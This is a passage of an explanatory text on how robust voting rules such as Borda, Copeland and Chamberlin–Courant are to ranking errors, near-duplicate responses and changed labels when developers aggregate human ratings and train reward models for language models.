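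Choosing the k responses with the highest Borda scores is one of the safer rules, because one swap raises only one score and lowers only one, so it can replace at most one member of the set. The same holds for the k highest Copeland scores, because a swap affects only one majority contest. To find the swap margin of a set chosen by Borda scores, a developer can apply the single-winner method to each pair of a member and an outsider, since the set changes as soon as any outsider overtakes any member.

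In contrast, one swap can replace the whole set under the Chamberlin–Courant rule, which is designed to give every rater at least one response they like. A common version scores a set by adding up the Borda points each rater gives to their favourite member. Suppose a developer wants two responses and has these five rankings.

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, C, B, D |
| 2 | D, A, B, C |
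| 3 | C, B, A, D |
| 4 | B, D, A, C |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |

The pair A and B scores 13, and no other pair scores more than 12. If rater 5 swaps A and C, the pair C and D scores 13 and no other pair scores more than 12, so both members of the winning pair change. Every rater's top two includes one response from each of these pairs, so the two pairs serve the raters almost equally well. A pair with one response from each gives at least one rater nothing better than a third choice. A and B have the two highest Borda scores before the swap. Afterwards A is still first, and B and C tie for second.

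The whole set can also change under single transferable vote, a rule that eliminates weak candidates in rounds. One swap may change who is eliminated first and so affect every later round. Bredereck and colleagues also ran experiments to estimate how many random swaps it takes on average to change the result under several rules. That average is a better measure of everyday stability than the count of replaced members, which measures the damage from one badly placed swap but not how often such a swap occurs.

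If raters only mark each response as acceptable or not, there are no rankings in which to swap responses. In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) study what happens in this case when one approval is added, removed, or moved from one response to another. Approval voting selects the responses with the most approvals, and any one of these changes replaces at most one selected response. Under most of the other rules they examine, including the approval version of Chamberlin–Courant, a single change can replace the whole selected set.

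Under satisfaction approval voting, the number of set members that can change depends on whether a rater adds an approval or moves one. Each rater divides one point equally among the responses they approve. If a rater approves A and B, each gets half a point. If the rater also approves C, A and B each get only a third, so one extra approval can push several members out of the set. If the rater instead moves an approval from B to C, A keeps its half point and only the scores of B and C change. At most one member then changes, as with a Borda swap, which also changes only two scores.

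## How well does Borda withstand random ranking errors?

Independent random errors rarely change a Borda result when there are many raters and the winner leads by a fair number of points per rater. These errors largely cancel out, so the winner can stay first after far more random swaps than its swap margin, which assumes the most damaging swaps. Errors that raters share don't cancel out, however many raters there are.

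### The Mallows model

Colin Mallows proposed the standard model of ranking errors in 1957. It starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the more adjacent swaps separate them from it. A ranking d swaps away has probability

φ^d / Z,

where φ is a noise level between 0 and 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. At φ = 0 the rater always submits the central ranking, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely.

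The central ranking can be a true ranking that all the raters are trying to report. Alternatively, each rater can have their own central ranking, the one they would submit without mistakes. The calculations below use the second interpretation because it suits raters with different tastes.

With four responses and φ = 0.5, a rater submits the intended ranking 20% of the time, and the submitted ranking differs from it by 1.64 adjacent swaps on average. The rater reverses a pair 33% of the time if the two responses are adjacent in the intended ranking, 24% if they are two places apart, and 16% if they are first and last.

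### How fast the errors average out

Suppose 500 raters have the opinions of Example 1, so 300 intend to submit A, B, C, D and 200 intend to submit B, C, D, A. With φ = 0.5, an item that a rater intends to rank first receives 2.27 points on average instead of 3, and an item the rater intends to rank last receives 0.73 instead of 0.

| Response | Score without errors | Expected score with errors |
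|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 827 |
| B | 1,200 | 982 |
| C | 700 | 724 |
| D | 200 | 468 |

The errors cut B's expected lead over A from 300 points to 155. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that bad luck wipes out the rest. If n independent quantities each lie in a range of width w, their sum falls short of its expected value by t or more with probability at most

exp(−2t² / (n · w²)).

One rater can put B up to m − 1 points ahead of A or the same number behind, so w is 2(m − 1). If the expected lead is g points per rater, the chance that A draws level is therefore at most

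exp(−n · g² / (2(m − 1)²)).

Here g is 0.31 and the bound is 6.9%. The same calculation for C and D adds less than 0.1 percentage points, so B keeps first place with probability at least 93%. Doubling the number of raters squares the bound for each challenger.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any independent errors in the given range, so its bound is very conservative. A normal approximation that uses the actual spread of the errors gives B about a four-in-a-million chance of losing. With 100 raters, the Hoeffding bound is 59%, too loose to be useful, while the approximation gives about 2%.

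On average, the 500 raters' rankings are off by a total of 819 swaps, yet 226 well-chosen swaps would be enough to unseat B. Random swaps do much less damage because many of them help B or don't involve it.

### Other rules under the same errors

The same errors affect plurality and pairwise majority differently. Both choose A in Example 1 when nobody makes a mistake. But the 300 raters who favour A over B rank the two next to each other, where they are easy to confuse, while the other 200 rank them three places apart. On average, the errors leave only 232 of the 500 raters with A above B, which is less than a majority. In Example 2, where four-fifths of the raters mean to submit A, B, C, D and the rest mean to submit B, C, D, A, all three rules choose A.

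| Rule | Winner in Example 1 | Chance it survives | Winner in Example 2 | Chance it survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | B | over 99.9% | A | 92% |
| Pairwise majority | A | 3% | A | over 99.9% |
| Plurality | A | 21% | A | over 99.9% |

These figures are normal approximations for 500 raters with φ = 0.5. Borda does worst in Example 2, where its winner has a narrow lead, but more raters would fix that. In Example 1, more raters make the other two rules more likely to err, because their expected result is already wrong.

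The 2019 paper *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* proves a general version of this contrast. It studies systems that predict people's preferences and then aggregate the predictions, so the errors come from the predictor. The paper shows that Borda is likely to give the same output on the noisy predictions as on the true preferences, and that no rule consistent with pairwise majorities, such as Copeland's or Kemeny's, is robust in this way.

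This is a strong argument for Borda if the goal is to recover the result the same rule would give without errors, but it doesn't show that this result is right. A supporter of Condorcet who sees the noisy data from Example 1 would also choose B, which is a mistake by their own standard. Switching to Borda wouldn't correct this, because Borda chooses B even from perfect data.

Even with Borda, random errors can reverse a very small lead, however many raters there are. At φ = 0.5, the expected points for the four intended places fall in steps of 0.505, 0.524 and 0.505. With very many raters, the noisy Borda count therefore behaves like a scoring rule with slightly unequal steps.

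### One random swap in the worst profile

An earlier result seems to contradict all this. Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka (2007), in *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments*, measured the chance that one random adjacent swap leaves the winner unchanged. They took each rule's worst profile and made each of the n(m − 1) possible swaps equally likely. For a scoring rule, let a be the number of steps between neighbouring places at which the points drop. The chance of survival in the worst profile is then at least

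(m − 1 − a)/(m − 1),

because swaps at the other steps change no scores. If the number of raters is a multiple of m, it is also at most (m − a)/m.

The Borda count has a drop at every step, so a is m − 1 and the worst-case chance lies between 0 and 1/m. Plurality has only one drop. With four responses, the worst-case chance is at most 25% for Borda and between 67% and 75% for plurality. Procaccia and colleagues conclude that Borda is very susceptible to errors and plurality is extremely robust.

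The profile behind the upper bound explains the difference. Four raters give the rankings ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so each response gets 6 Borda points. If the tie-break picks A, then 3 of the 12 possible swaps of adjacent responses move A up and keep it in first place. Each of the other 9 moves another response up and makes it the winner. The four responses also tie under plurality, but only the four swaps between first and second place change the vote counts. One of those helps A, and the other three change the winner.

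This is weak evidence against Borda. A winner chosen by a tie-break has no lead, and plurality does better only because two thirds of the swaps don't affect its scores. Adding raters also doesn't improve the measure, since 4,000 raters in the same four groups still produce a tie. No single swap changes the Borda winner in Example 1, but 4 of the 15 possible swaps change it in Example 2.

For several random swaps, the paper proves that the chance of survival is at least the lower bound for one swap raised to the power of the number of swaps. For plurality with four responses and two swaps, this guarantees at least a 44% chance. The result gives no useful guarantee for Borda because its lower bound for one swap is 0.

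### Simulated elections

Experiments on more typical profiles favour Borda. In 2020, Boehmer and colleagues took 800 synthetic elections with 10 candidates and 100 voters, drawn from models that ranged from completely random rankings to near-unanimity. They excluded elections with tied winners. For each remaining election, they sampled 500 elections that were a fixed number of swaps away and recorded how often the original winner still won. They then found the smallest number of swaps at which the original winner's chance of winning fell below 50%, which they call the 50%-winner threshold.

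Distances are fractions of the largest possible number of swaps, and completely random rankings would average 0.5. Under Borda, the most common threshold by far was 0.45, so many winners withstood errors until the rankings were nearly random. Under plurality, thresholds were spread much more evenly, with small peaks at 0.1 and 0.45. Plurality winners were considerably more fragile when there were more candidates, and with 20 candidates most had thresholds of 0.15 or less. The number of candidates had a much weaker effect on Borda winners.

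The paper gives two reasons. A candidate who loses under plurality may be second in many rankings, so a few swaps between first and second place can put that candidate ahead of the winner. The plurality winner also has the most first places to lose, while a typical candidate under Borda is about as likely to gain a point from a random swap as to lose one.

Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022) compared five rules in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*. They used the Mallows model both to generate the elections, with one central ranking for all 100 voters, and to add errors to the rankings. They rescaled the noise so that 0 means no errors and 1 means completely random rankings. With 10 candidates, a level of 0.4 means an average of 9 swaps per ranking.

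Copeland and Borda had the most robust winners, followed by Bucklin's rule (which elects the candidate that reaches a majority with the fewest places counted), single transferable vote and plurality. The gap was widest when the original rankings were completely random, with an average threshold of about 0.2 for plurality and single transferable vote and about 0.4 for the other three rules.

The advantage does not extend to every kind of electorate. Boehmer and colleagues also reversed each ranking with probability 30% or 50%, which splits the voters into opposed camps. Suppose slightly more than half the voters share one ranking and the rest submit its exact reverse. Under single transferable vote, the last two candidates left are usually at opposite ends of every ranking, so the loser needs nine swaps in one ranking to pass the winner. Under Borda and Copeland, the closest challenger is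 the candidate next to the winner, and a few single swaps are enough. Boehmer and colleagues think this fragility is appropriate because the result depends on a small difference in size between the two camps. A developer whose raters disagree this sharply about values should still expect less protection from Borda than the averages suggest.

### Real elections and the score gap

The 2022 paper also studied real contests, each under its own rule. The results are limited evidence about Borda itself, but they show how sensitive real winners can be. The paper treated each Formula 1 race as a voter that ranks the drivers. Across 38 seasons, the average threshold was 0.36, and eight seasons were below 0.1. With an average of five random swaps over the whole season, the 2007 champion lost the title 22% of the time.

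Political results were more stable. The data covered local elections in 1,317 Polish cities, with each constituency treated as a voter that ranks the parties. Among the elections without a tie, the party with the most seats had an average threshold of 0.78. Only 7 thresholds were below 0.2.

A winner's lead over the runner-up is an imperfect guide to how secure the win is. The linear correlation between the lead and the threshold was 0.66 in Formula 1 and 0.48 in the Polish elections. The 2008 Formula 1 champion led by one point but remained the most likely winner at every noise level plotted, while the 2010 champion led by six points and his chance of winning fell below 50% at a noise level of just 0.0475.

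In the 2020 experiments, the winner's lead was a better guide to robustness under Borda than under plurality. With 100 voters and 10 candidates, where the highest possible score is 900, winners who led by more than 50 points were very robust. Winners who led by around 20 could become less secure at small distances from the original rankings, but they usually stayed the most likely winner up to much larger distances. With leads under 10, some winners held out well and others fell behind at the smallest distance tested. A large Borda lead is therefore good evidence of robustness, but if the lead is small, a simulation with the actual rankings is needed.

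### Is Borda the most stable fair rule?

Heilman conjectured in *Noise Stability of Ranked Choice Voting* (2022) that, among fair rules that never elect a Condorcet loser, Borda best preserves the result when rankings are randomly corrupted. His 2020 survey, *Designing Stable Elections*, had left open how to state such a conjecture for ranked voting.

The setting is more abstract than the experiments. A large number of voters submit independent, completely random rankings. Noise then replaces each ranking, with probability ε, by a new random one. "Fair" means that every candidate has the same chance of winning and that each voter has only a small influence on the result. Without the limit on influence, a dictatorship would be the most stable rule, since its result changes only if noise replaces the dictator's ranking.

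Heilman's simulations estimated how often the winner changes.

| Rule | 3 candidates, ε = 1% | 3 candidates, ε = 10% | 4 candidates, ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6.6% | 20.9% | 25.1% |
| Borda | 6.6% | 21.4% | 25.5% |
| Kemeny | 7.1% | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Instant runoff | 7.8% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| Copeland | 11.7% | 24.3% | 31.2% |

Copeland comes last here but did best in the experiments with the Mallows model. Ties probably explain much of the difference. About 9% of large random profiles with three candidates have no Condorcet winner, and Copeland then produces a three-way tie. Breaking these ties at random would change the winner in about 6% of all profiles even without noise. Boehmer and colleagues count a candidate that ties for first place as a winner.

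Heilman proves that Borda and plurality become equally stable as the number of voters grows, and the argument extends to every scoring rule. When rankings are completely random, the candidates' scores approach a normal distribution that has the same shape under every scoring rule after the points are rescaled. Redrawing a share ε of the rankings lowers the correlation between the old and new scores to 1 − ε under every rule. The conjecture covers only rules that never elect a Condorcet loser, so it doesn't claim that Borda is more stable than plurality. Borda is the only scoring rule that meets this condition.

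Borda's stability equals plurality's in the limit, which also links the Borda conjecture to an older one, Plurality is Stablest. The older conjecture says that no fair rule is more stable than plurality when each voter names one candidate. Heilman proves that if it holds at some noise level, the Borda conjecture holds at that level too, because any fair rule more stable than Borda would also be more stable than plurality.

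The older conjecture remains open in general. Most recently, *Three Candidate Plurality is Stablest for Correlations at most 1/10* (Heilman, 2023) proves it for three candidates and correlations from −0.0234 to 0.1082. This greatly extends the previous result, which covered only correlations up to 10 to the power of −10¹⁰. But since the correlation is 1 − ε, the positive part of the new range requires noise to redraw at least 89% of the rankings, and no developer would use data that bad. For realistic error rates, and for four or more candidates, simulations support the Borda conjecture but no one has proved it. Heilman does not suggest which rule is most stable among those that always elect the Condorcet winner.

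The type of noise also matters. Heilman notes that exchanging two randomly chosen candidates, anywhere in the ranking, leads to an equivalent conjecture with a different ε. Under adjacent swaps, however, scoring rules are no longer equally robust. Suppose one ranking in ten undergoes a random adjacent swap. With three candidates and many random rankings, the correlation is 0.95 under Borda and 0.925 under plurality, so the winner changes in about 15% and 18% of cases respectively. With ten candidates, these swaps do as much damage as redrawing 0.12% of the rankings under Borda and 1.2% under plurality. This helps explain why plurality matches Borda in Heilman's simulations but does much worse in those of Boehmer and colleagues.

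### Counting wins in noisy comparisons

Many raters compare two responses at a time instead of ranking them all. Nihar Shah and Martin Wainwright, in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018), study a simple method for such data that ranks items by the number of comparisons they win. They call it the Copeland counting algorithm, but it counts every win and ignores which item in each pair wins the majority, so it estimates Borda scores.

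Their guarantee needs no Bradley–Terry model. Each pair can have any win probability at all, and the probabilities may even form cycles. The target is the set of k items with the highest average chance of beating a random opponent. The sampling is much more restricted. In each of r rounds, every pair has the same chance p of a comparison, and all outcomes are independent. Counting wins then finds the correct k of m items with high probability if the gap in average win chance between the last item in the set and the first one outside it is at least a constant times

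√(log m / (m · p · r)).

No other method can succeed with gaps smaller than this by more than a constant factor.

Suppose that in Example 1 every pair gets r labels, each from a newly drawn rater, so the choice of rater is also random. B wins 80% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that A wins at least as many comparisons as B is at most exp(−0.09r), which falls below 1% at 52 labels per pair.

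The optimality applies only to the Borda order. With enough labels, counting wins will almost certainly pick B, even though a majority of raters prefer A. The guarantee also requires even sampling, so developers can't rely on it if the language model's tendencies determine which pairs appear.

### Errors that raters share

All these guarantees assume that raters make mistakes independently. Suppose that raters tend to favour long responses, and that A is the longest response in Example 1. The three raters who rank A first keep the same rankings. If the two who would put A last on its merits move it up two places, their rankings become B, A, C, D, and A beats B by 13 points to 12.

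A larger panel doesn't help. With 500 raters in the same proportions, A wins by 1,300 points to 1,200. If the error affects only some of the raters who would put A last, A wins only when it affects more than three quarters of them. Adding raters makes B's victory more certain below that threshold and A's more certain above it. Above the threshold, the calculated confidence in the wrong winner therefore grows with the panel if the errors are treated as independent.

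A shared error can also vary from one batch of ratings to the next. For example, raters may all misread the same ambiguous instruction. If the errors of any two raters have correlation c, then n raters average out errors only as well as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent ones. With c = 0.05, 500 raters are worth about 19, and no number of raters is worth more than 20.

Rankings alone can't show whether raters favour A because it is long or because it is good, since both would produce the same data. A developer needs other evidence, such as comparisons between a response and a padded version of it with the same content.

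## How does the result depend on which responses are ranked?

Adding or removing a response can change the Borda winner even if no rater changes their opinion. In Example 1, three raters rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. The table shows what happens if a developer drops D, drops both C and D, or adds slightly worse copies of A. Every rater ranks the first copy, A′, directly below A and the second, A″, directly below A′.

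| Slate | Points for A | Points for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 9 | 12 | B leads by 3 |
| A, B, C | 6 | 7 | B leads by 1 |
| A, B | 3 | 2 | A leads by 1 |
| A, A′, B, C, D | 14 | 14 | tie |
| A, A′, A″, B, C, D | 19 | 16 | A leads by 3 |

Three raters prefer A to B and two prefer B to A in every row.

### Responses in between

The gap between A and B in one rater's points is one more than the number of responses the rater ranks between them. When all the responses are ranked, three raters place A directly above B, and each gives A a one-point lead. The other two rank B above A with C and D in between, and each gives B a three-point lead, so B is ahead by 6 − 3 = 3. Without C and D, those two raters each give B a lead of only one point, so A is ahead by 3 − 2 = 1.

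The three raters who prefer A rank the copy A′ between A and B, which doubles A's lead over B to two points in each of their rankings. The other two raters rank A′ last, which does not change the gap between A and B. A's lead among the first three raters and B's lead among the other two then both total six points, so A and B tie.

*Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that adding enough copies like these, ranked below a response, can always make it beat the Borda leader, however large the lead, as long as at least one rater prefers it to the leader. Suppose 99 of 100 raters prefer X to Y. If 99 slightly worse copies of Y are added, Y wins by 9,901 points to 9,900.

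This only works if raters agree that the copies are worse. If A and its duplicate each win half of their comparisons with each other, the duplicate adds 2.5 points to A and 2 to B, so it reduces B's lead by only half a point. A duplicate of B also reduces the lead by half a point, because three raters prefer A to B. Seven exact duplicates of either A or B would put A ahead. A duplicate of C, however, adds two points to B's lead.

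### Arrow's independence condition

Arrow's independence condition, also called independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the order of two responses in the combined ranking depend only on how each rater orders those two. Borda violates it because the gap between their scores also depends on how many other responses each rater places between them.

In an example from Maskin, 45 of 100 raters rank x, z, y and 55 rank y, x, z. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, x has 145 points and y has 110. If the 45 raters move z to last place, x still has 145 points but y has 155. So y now beats x, although nobody has changed their mind about x and y.

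Arrow's condition doesn't mention removing a response, but under Borda, removing z changes the gap between x and y exactly as moving z to the bottom of every ranking would. This is because a response that everyone ranks last adds the same number of points to all the others.

Maskin doesn't count z as a spoiler here, since nobody ranks it first, so it takes no first places from y. He treats z's position as evidence of how strongly the 45 raters prefer x to y.

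This defence gives a reason to accept the first three rows of the table. With independent uniform valuations, B leads A by 6/5 to 3/5 on the full slate and by 1 to 3/4 without D, but A leads B by 1 to 2/3 without C or D. On this view, the winner changes because the developer learns more from a longer slate about how strongly the raters feel, so the longest slate gives the best-informed answer.

A developer could instead ask raters how strongly they prefer one response to another. Maskin objects that we can test a stated ranking by offering the person a choice, but have no similar test for a stated intensity. He adds that people have a reason to exaggerate the strength of their preferences even when there are only two options. That worry applies more to voters than to paid raters, who usually have little stake in which response wins.

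The defence doesn't work for copies, because a copy's value is not independent of the original's. If A′ is a copy of A, a rater who places it between A and B gives almost no evidence of a stronger preference between A and B, but Borda counts A′ like any other response. Maskin's weakened independence condition doesn't prevent this.

Copies are common in generated text because, as Halpern and colleagues explain, a language model tends to concentrate on a few answers, each of which it can word in many ways. The number of versions of an answer on a slate therefore depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses as well as on what people prefer. A wins if the model writes it three times, each version a little worse than the last, but B wins if the model writes A only once. The argument from strength of preference is therefore reasonable for a slate of clearly different responses,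 but weak for a raw sample from a model.

### Are C and D copies of B?

Social choice theory defines copies using only the rankings. A group of responses are clones if every rater ranks them consecutively. Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987 that removing all but one of a group of clones should not change the result, except that the remaining clone should win if one of the removed clones had won.

B, C and D are clones by this definition, because every rater in Example 1 puts A either first or last. If C and D are removed, A beats B by three raters to two. So a rule that satisfies Tideman's condition and follows the majority when there are two responses must choose A from all four responses. Borda chooses B, which violates the condition.

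But the rankings don't show that B, C and D resemble one another. They would be the same if the three were quite different and A was a response that people either loved or hated. Small panels also produce clones by chance. If five raters ranked four responses at random, a given pair would be adjacent in all five rankings with probability 1/32, which gives an average of about 0.19 such pairs per slate.

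In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) looks for clones in real rankings. In 22 of 48 figure skating competitions, each with seven to nine judges, at least one pair of skaters were perfect clones. None of 1,070 Scottish local elections had such a pair, even though parties often ran several candidates, but these elections had far more voters than the competitions had judges. The paper also studies 2,581 slates of the same size as Example 1, with five people ranking four statements. A language model wrote each slate's statements from the group's opinions, and Delemazure notes that they are often very similar because they all come from the same input.

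Since perfect clones are rare in large groups, Delemazure measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other. However small that share is, no rule that picks the majority winner between two candidates is always unaffected by near-clones. Suppose k voters rank a, b, c; another k rank c, b, a; and one ranks a, c, b. Then b and c are perfect clones, and a and b are near-clones because only the last voter ranks them apart. If a wins, its near-clone b should win once a is removed, but c then beats b by one vote. If b or c wins, the other should win once the winner is removed, but a then beats it by one vote.

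This result is less damaging to aggregation than it seems, because the example is almost perfectly balanced and b counts as close to both a and c even though nearly everyone puts a and c at opposite ends. In the real data, Delemazure found that the closer two near-clones were to being perfect clones, the less likely removing one of them was to change the outcome.

### Near-duplicates in reward-model training

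In reward-model training, the distribution that supplies the compared responses serves as the slate, so near-duplicates change how much each opponent counts toward a response's score. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) study how to keep scores stable when near-duplicates are added. They represent each response as a list of numbers, such as a text embedding, which a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance between two lists measures how different the responses are.

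A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that whenever someone adds a new response within ε of an existing one, the two get scores within δ of each other and no existing response's score changes by more than δ. The definition assumes that the win rates in the data match those of the whole population of raters. It is stricter than Tideman's condition because it covers every score, not only the winner.

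Bradley–Terry training fails this test even for an exact copy. In the paper's counterexample, 40% of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, 30% rank them Z, X, Y, and 30% rank them Y, Z, X. Their choices are noisy, so a rater picks the better of two adjacent responses in their ranking 10 times out of 11, and their favourite over their least favourite 100 times out of 101. The table gives the sum of each response's win rates against its opponents.

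| Response | Total against X, Y and Z | Total after adding a copy of Z |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| Y | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| Z | 0.91 | 1.41 |

Y beats Z 64% of the time, while X beats Z only 45%, so adding a copy of Z helps Y more than it helps X, and Y takes first place. The copy is at distance zero from Z, so no choice of ε can prevent this change. A developer could merge exact copies before training, but this doesn't help with responses that differ by a word or two.

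### A loss that discounts crowded responses

The repair that Procaccia and colleagues propose gives less weight to responses that have close neighbours. Imagine the space of all possible responses, and assign every point in it to the nearest response in the data. The weight w(x) is the share of the space that x receives. If p(x, y) is the share of comparisons that x wins against y, training minimises

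Σ w(x) · w(y) · p(x, y) · log(1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y)))) + (λ/2) · Σ w(x) · r(x)².

In the paper's illustration, the space is a unit square with responses at three corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. Together they have 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24.

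The proof that this loss is robust assumes that raters' tastes are continuous, so a small change to a response changes its value to any rater only slightly. A near-copy takes part of the original's weight and wins about as often against everything else, which leaves the loss almost unchanged. Because the penalty term gives the loss a single minimum, the scores also hardly move. For a given set of responses, the bound on how far the scores move shrinks with the square root of the distance between the copy and the original.

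The new scores rank each response x by its weighted average win rate, Σ w(y) · p(x, y), where p(x, x) = 1/2. This is still a Borda score, but against opponents spread evenly over the space of possible responses instead of the sampled opponents. If all responses have the same weight, the ranking is the ordinary Borda ranking.

### The Paris experiment

Procaccia and colleagues tested both losses on descriptions of Paris. For each comparison, they drew two topics at random from food, art and romance, and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini write a new description focused on each. The same model played the raters. In 40% of comparisons, they told it to act as someone who liked romance best, then art, then food; in 30%, food, then romance, then art; and in 30%, art, then food, then romance. A second dataset added "restaurants" as a fourth topic, a near-copy of food. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

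The researchers trained small neural networks on the descriptions' embeddings and averaged the scores over 20 runs. With the standard loss, romance had the highest average score in the original data, but art had the highest once restaurants were included. With the weighted loss, the average scores for the three topics were about the same in both datasets.

The theory predicts the change under the standard loss. If the simulated raters always followed their stated tastes and treated restaurants as food, romance would win 53% of its comparisons in the original data and art would win 50%, counting comparisons within a topic as ties. In the second dataset, where food and restaurants make up half of the draws, art would win 55% and romance 50%.

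This is good evidence that near-duplicates can change a trained reward model, but it doesn't show how often they do. The raters' tastes form a majority cycle, which makes the result unusually easy to change. The paper says that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" may not split so sharply into topics.

The evidence for this choice of weights is weaker. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from a cube with 1,500 dimensions, one for each number in an embedding. Most such points probably don't resemble any real description, so the response nearest to one of them may not be in a sparser part of the data. The researchers acknowledge that the cube may contain many unreasonable answers. They repeated the test with a space closer to the observed responses, and romance came first in both datasets.

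### What the repair takes for granted

The guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance and the space of possible responses, all of which a developer has to choose. Halpern and colleagues say the work shifts from finding duplicates to specifying when two responses count as close. For example, "Take this medicine with food" and "Take this medicine without food" differ by one word but give opposite advice. An embedding that puts them close together either breaks the assumption that raters' tastes are continuous or satisfies it only if their values can change very steeply. In the second case, the guarantee covers only much closer copies.

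These choices can decide the winner in Example 1, where B still wins only if C and D have more than a fifth of the total weight. Two developers with identical labels could therefore train towards different responses if one developer's embedding gives C and D large regions of the space and the other's gives them small ones. The weighted loss makes the result depend less on sampling but more on the embedding.

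The weights can also help when the proof's assumptions fail. The proof assumes continuous tastes, and the copy A′ breaks that assumption if it is very close to A but every rater still prefers A. Suppose A, B, C and D start with equal weights, and A then splits its weight of one quarter with A′. B's weighted win rate is 0.725, while A's is at most 0.70 for any split. B stays ahead, whereas an ordinary Borda count would end in a tie.

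The theory assumes that every pair of responses has been compared enough times, but in practice a newly generated response may appear in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses and treating each group as one item with many comparisons. The developer then has to decide how broad the groups should be. In the Paris data, putting food and restaurants in one group would remove the copy, but only if the group counts as one opponent however many descriptions it contains.

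According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) reweight the loss with a different aim, to make the fit respect unanimous and majority preferences, and also analyse the fit's robustness to clones.

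## How sensitive is a trained reward model to a few changed labels?

A few changed labels can reverse how a reward model ranks two responses, even if no label on that pair changes. One network computes all the scores from shared parameters, so training on one comparison also changes the scores of other responses. Small changes matter most where scores are close or where the fit depends on comparisons in which almost all labels favor the same response. Policy training can then magnify the effects of these changes.

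### How one label moves other scores

With free scores, a training step on the label "x beats y" raises the score of x, lowers the score of y and leaves the rest alone. Shared parameters change this. The simplest case is a linear reward model, which describes each response by a list of numbers φ(x), its features, and scores it as r(x) = θ · φ(x), where θ holds one weight per feature. A small step of size η on that label changes θ by

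η · (1 − σ(r(x) − r(y))) · (φ(x) − φ(y)).

The gap between two other responses u and v then changes by

η · (1 − σ(r(x) − r(y))) · [(φ(x) − φ(y)) · (φ(u) − φ(v))].

The term in square brackets is positive if u differs from v in much the same way as x differs from y, and negative if the differences point in opposite directions. Its magnitude grows with the size of both differences. For a deep network, the formula still holds for small steps if we replace the features with the derivatives of the score with respect to each parameter.

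### A unanimous preference reversed

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that a reward model with shared parameters can reverse a unanimous preference. For a broad class of convex losses that includes the Bradley–Terry loss, there are cases where every rater prefers one response to another but the best linear fit ranks the two the other way round. This can happen even if every rater compares every pair and each rater's own ranking could come from a linear reward. It can't happen if each response has its own free score, because a response that everyone ranks above another has the higher Borda score.

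The original construction uses six responses. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) uses only four. It treats principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the raters. Unanimity is more realistic in this setting, because two principles agree on how to rank a pair of responses far more often than hundreds of people do.

In a small example of the same kind, two raters look only at helpfulness and a third looks only at harmlessness. The features are marks out of ten for helpfulness and for harmlessness.

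| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Borda score | Free score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 9 | 1 | 6 | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| Q | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| P′ | 1.1 | 9.1 | 5 | 1.14 | −0.01 |
| P | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

P′ is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than P, so all three raters prefer it. The linear fit ranks P′ below P because the weights on harmlessness (−0.114) and helpfulness (−0.005) are both negative, although every rater wants more of one or the other.

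The reason is easier to see without P′. Two of the three raters prefer Q to P, and two of the three prefer R to Q. The loss favours a moderate gap at each step, because a large gap would add too much loss on the dissenting rater's label. Harmlessness falls by 4 marks at both steps, while helpfulness rises by 2 and then by 6. A negative weight on harmlessness alone gives two equal gaps of 0.47, the same as if each response's score could be set freely. A weight on helpfulness alone would make the second gap three times the first.

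Adding P′ back barely changes this fit. By the formula above, a label's effect on the gap between P′ and P depends on the inner product of the feature differences. This is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 for the label "P′ beats P" and 2 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.1 = −0.2 for "Q beats P". If the model is equally unsure of both pairs, one "Q beats P" label lowers P′ relative to P ten times as much as one "P′ beats P" label raises it.

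The same leverage makes the fit sensitive to mistakes. Suppose one of the two helpfulness raters accidentally marks P as better than Q. That changes one of 18 labels, and the weights become 0.19 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. P′ now ranks above P, and Q drops from second place to last. With 300 raters in the same proportions, changing 29 of the 1,800 labels is enough to put P′ back above P if all 29 are on the pair P and Q. A few changed labels can therefore undo the error in the original fit, but a developer who looked only at the unanimous labels on P′ and P would find nothing to correct.

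Training on majority labels does not solve the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* also proves that every linear rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair violates unanimity on some profile.

### Do larger models avoid the problem?

For any given slate, a flexible enough reward model respects unanimity, but a model of the same fixed complexity can violate it on another slate. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree in the features, and for networks with one hidden layer of fixed width whose parameters stay within suitable bounds. They conjecture the same for deeper networks of fixed size.

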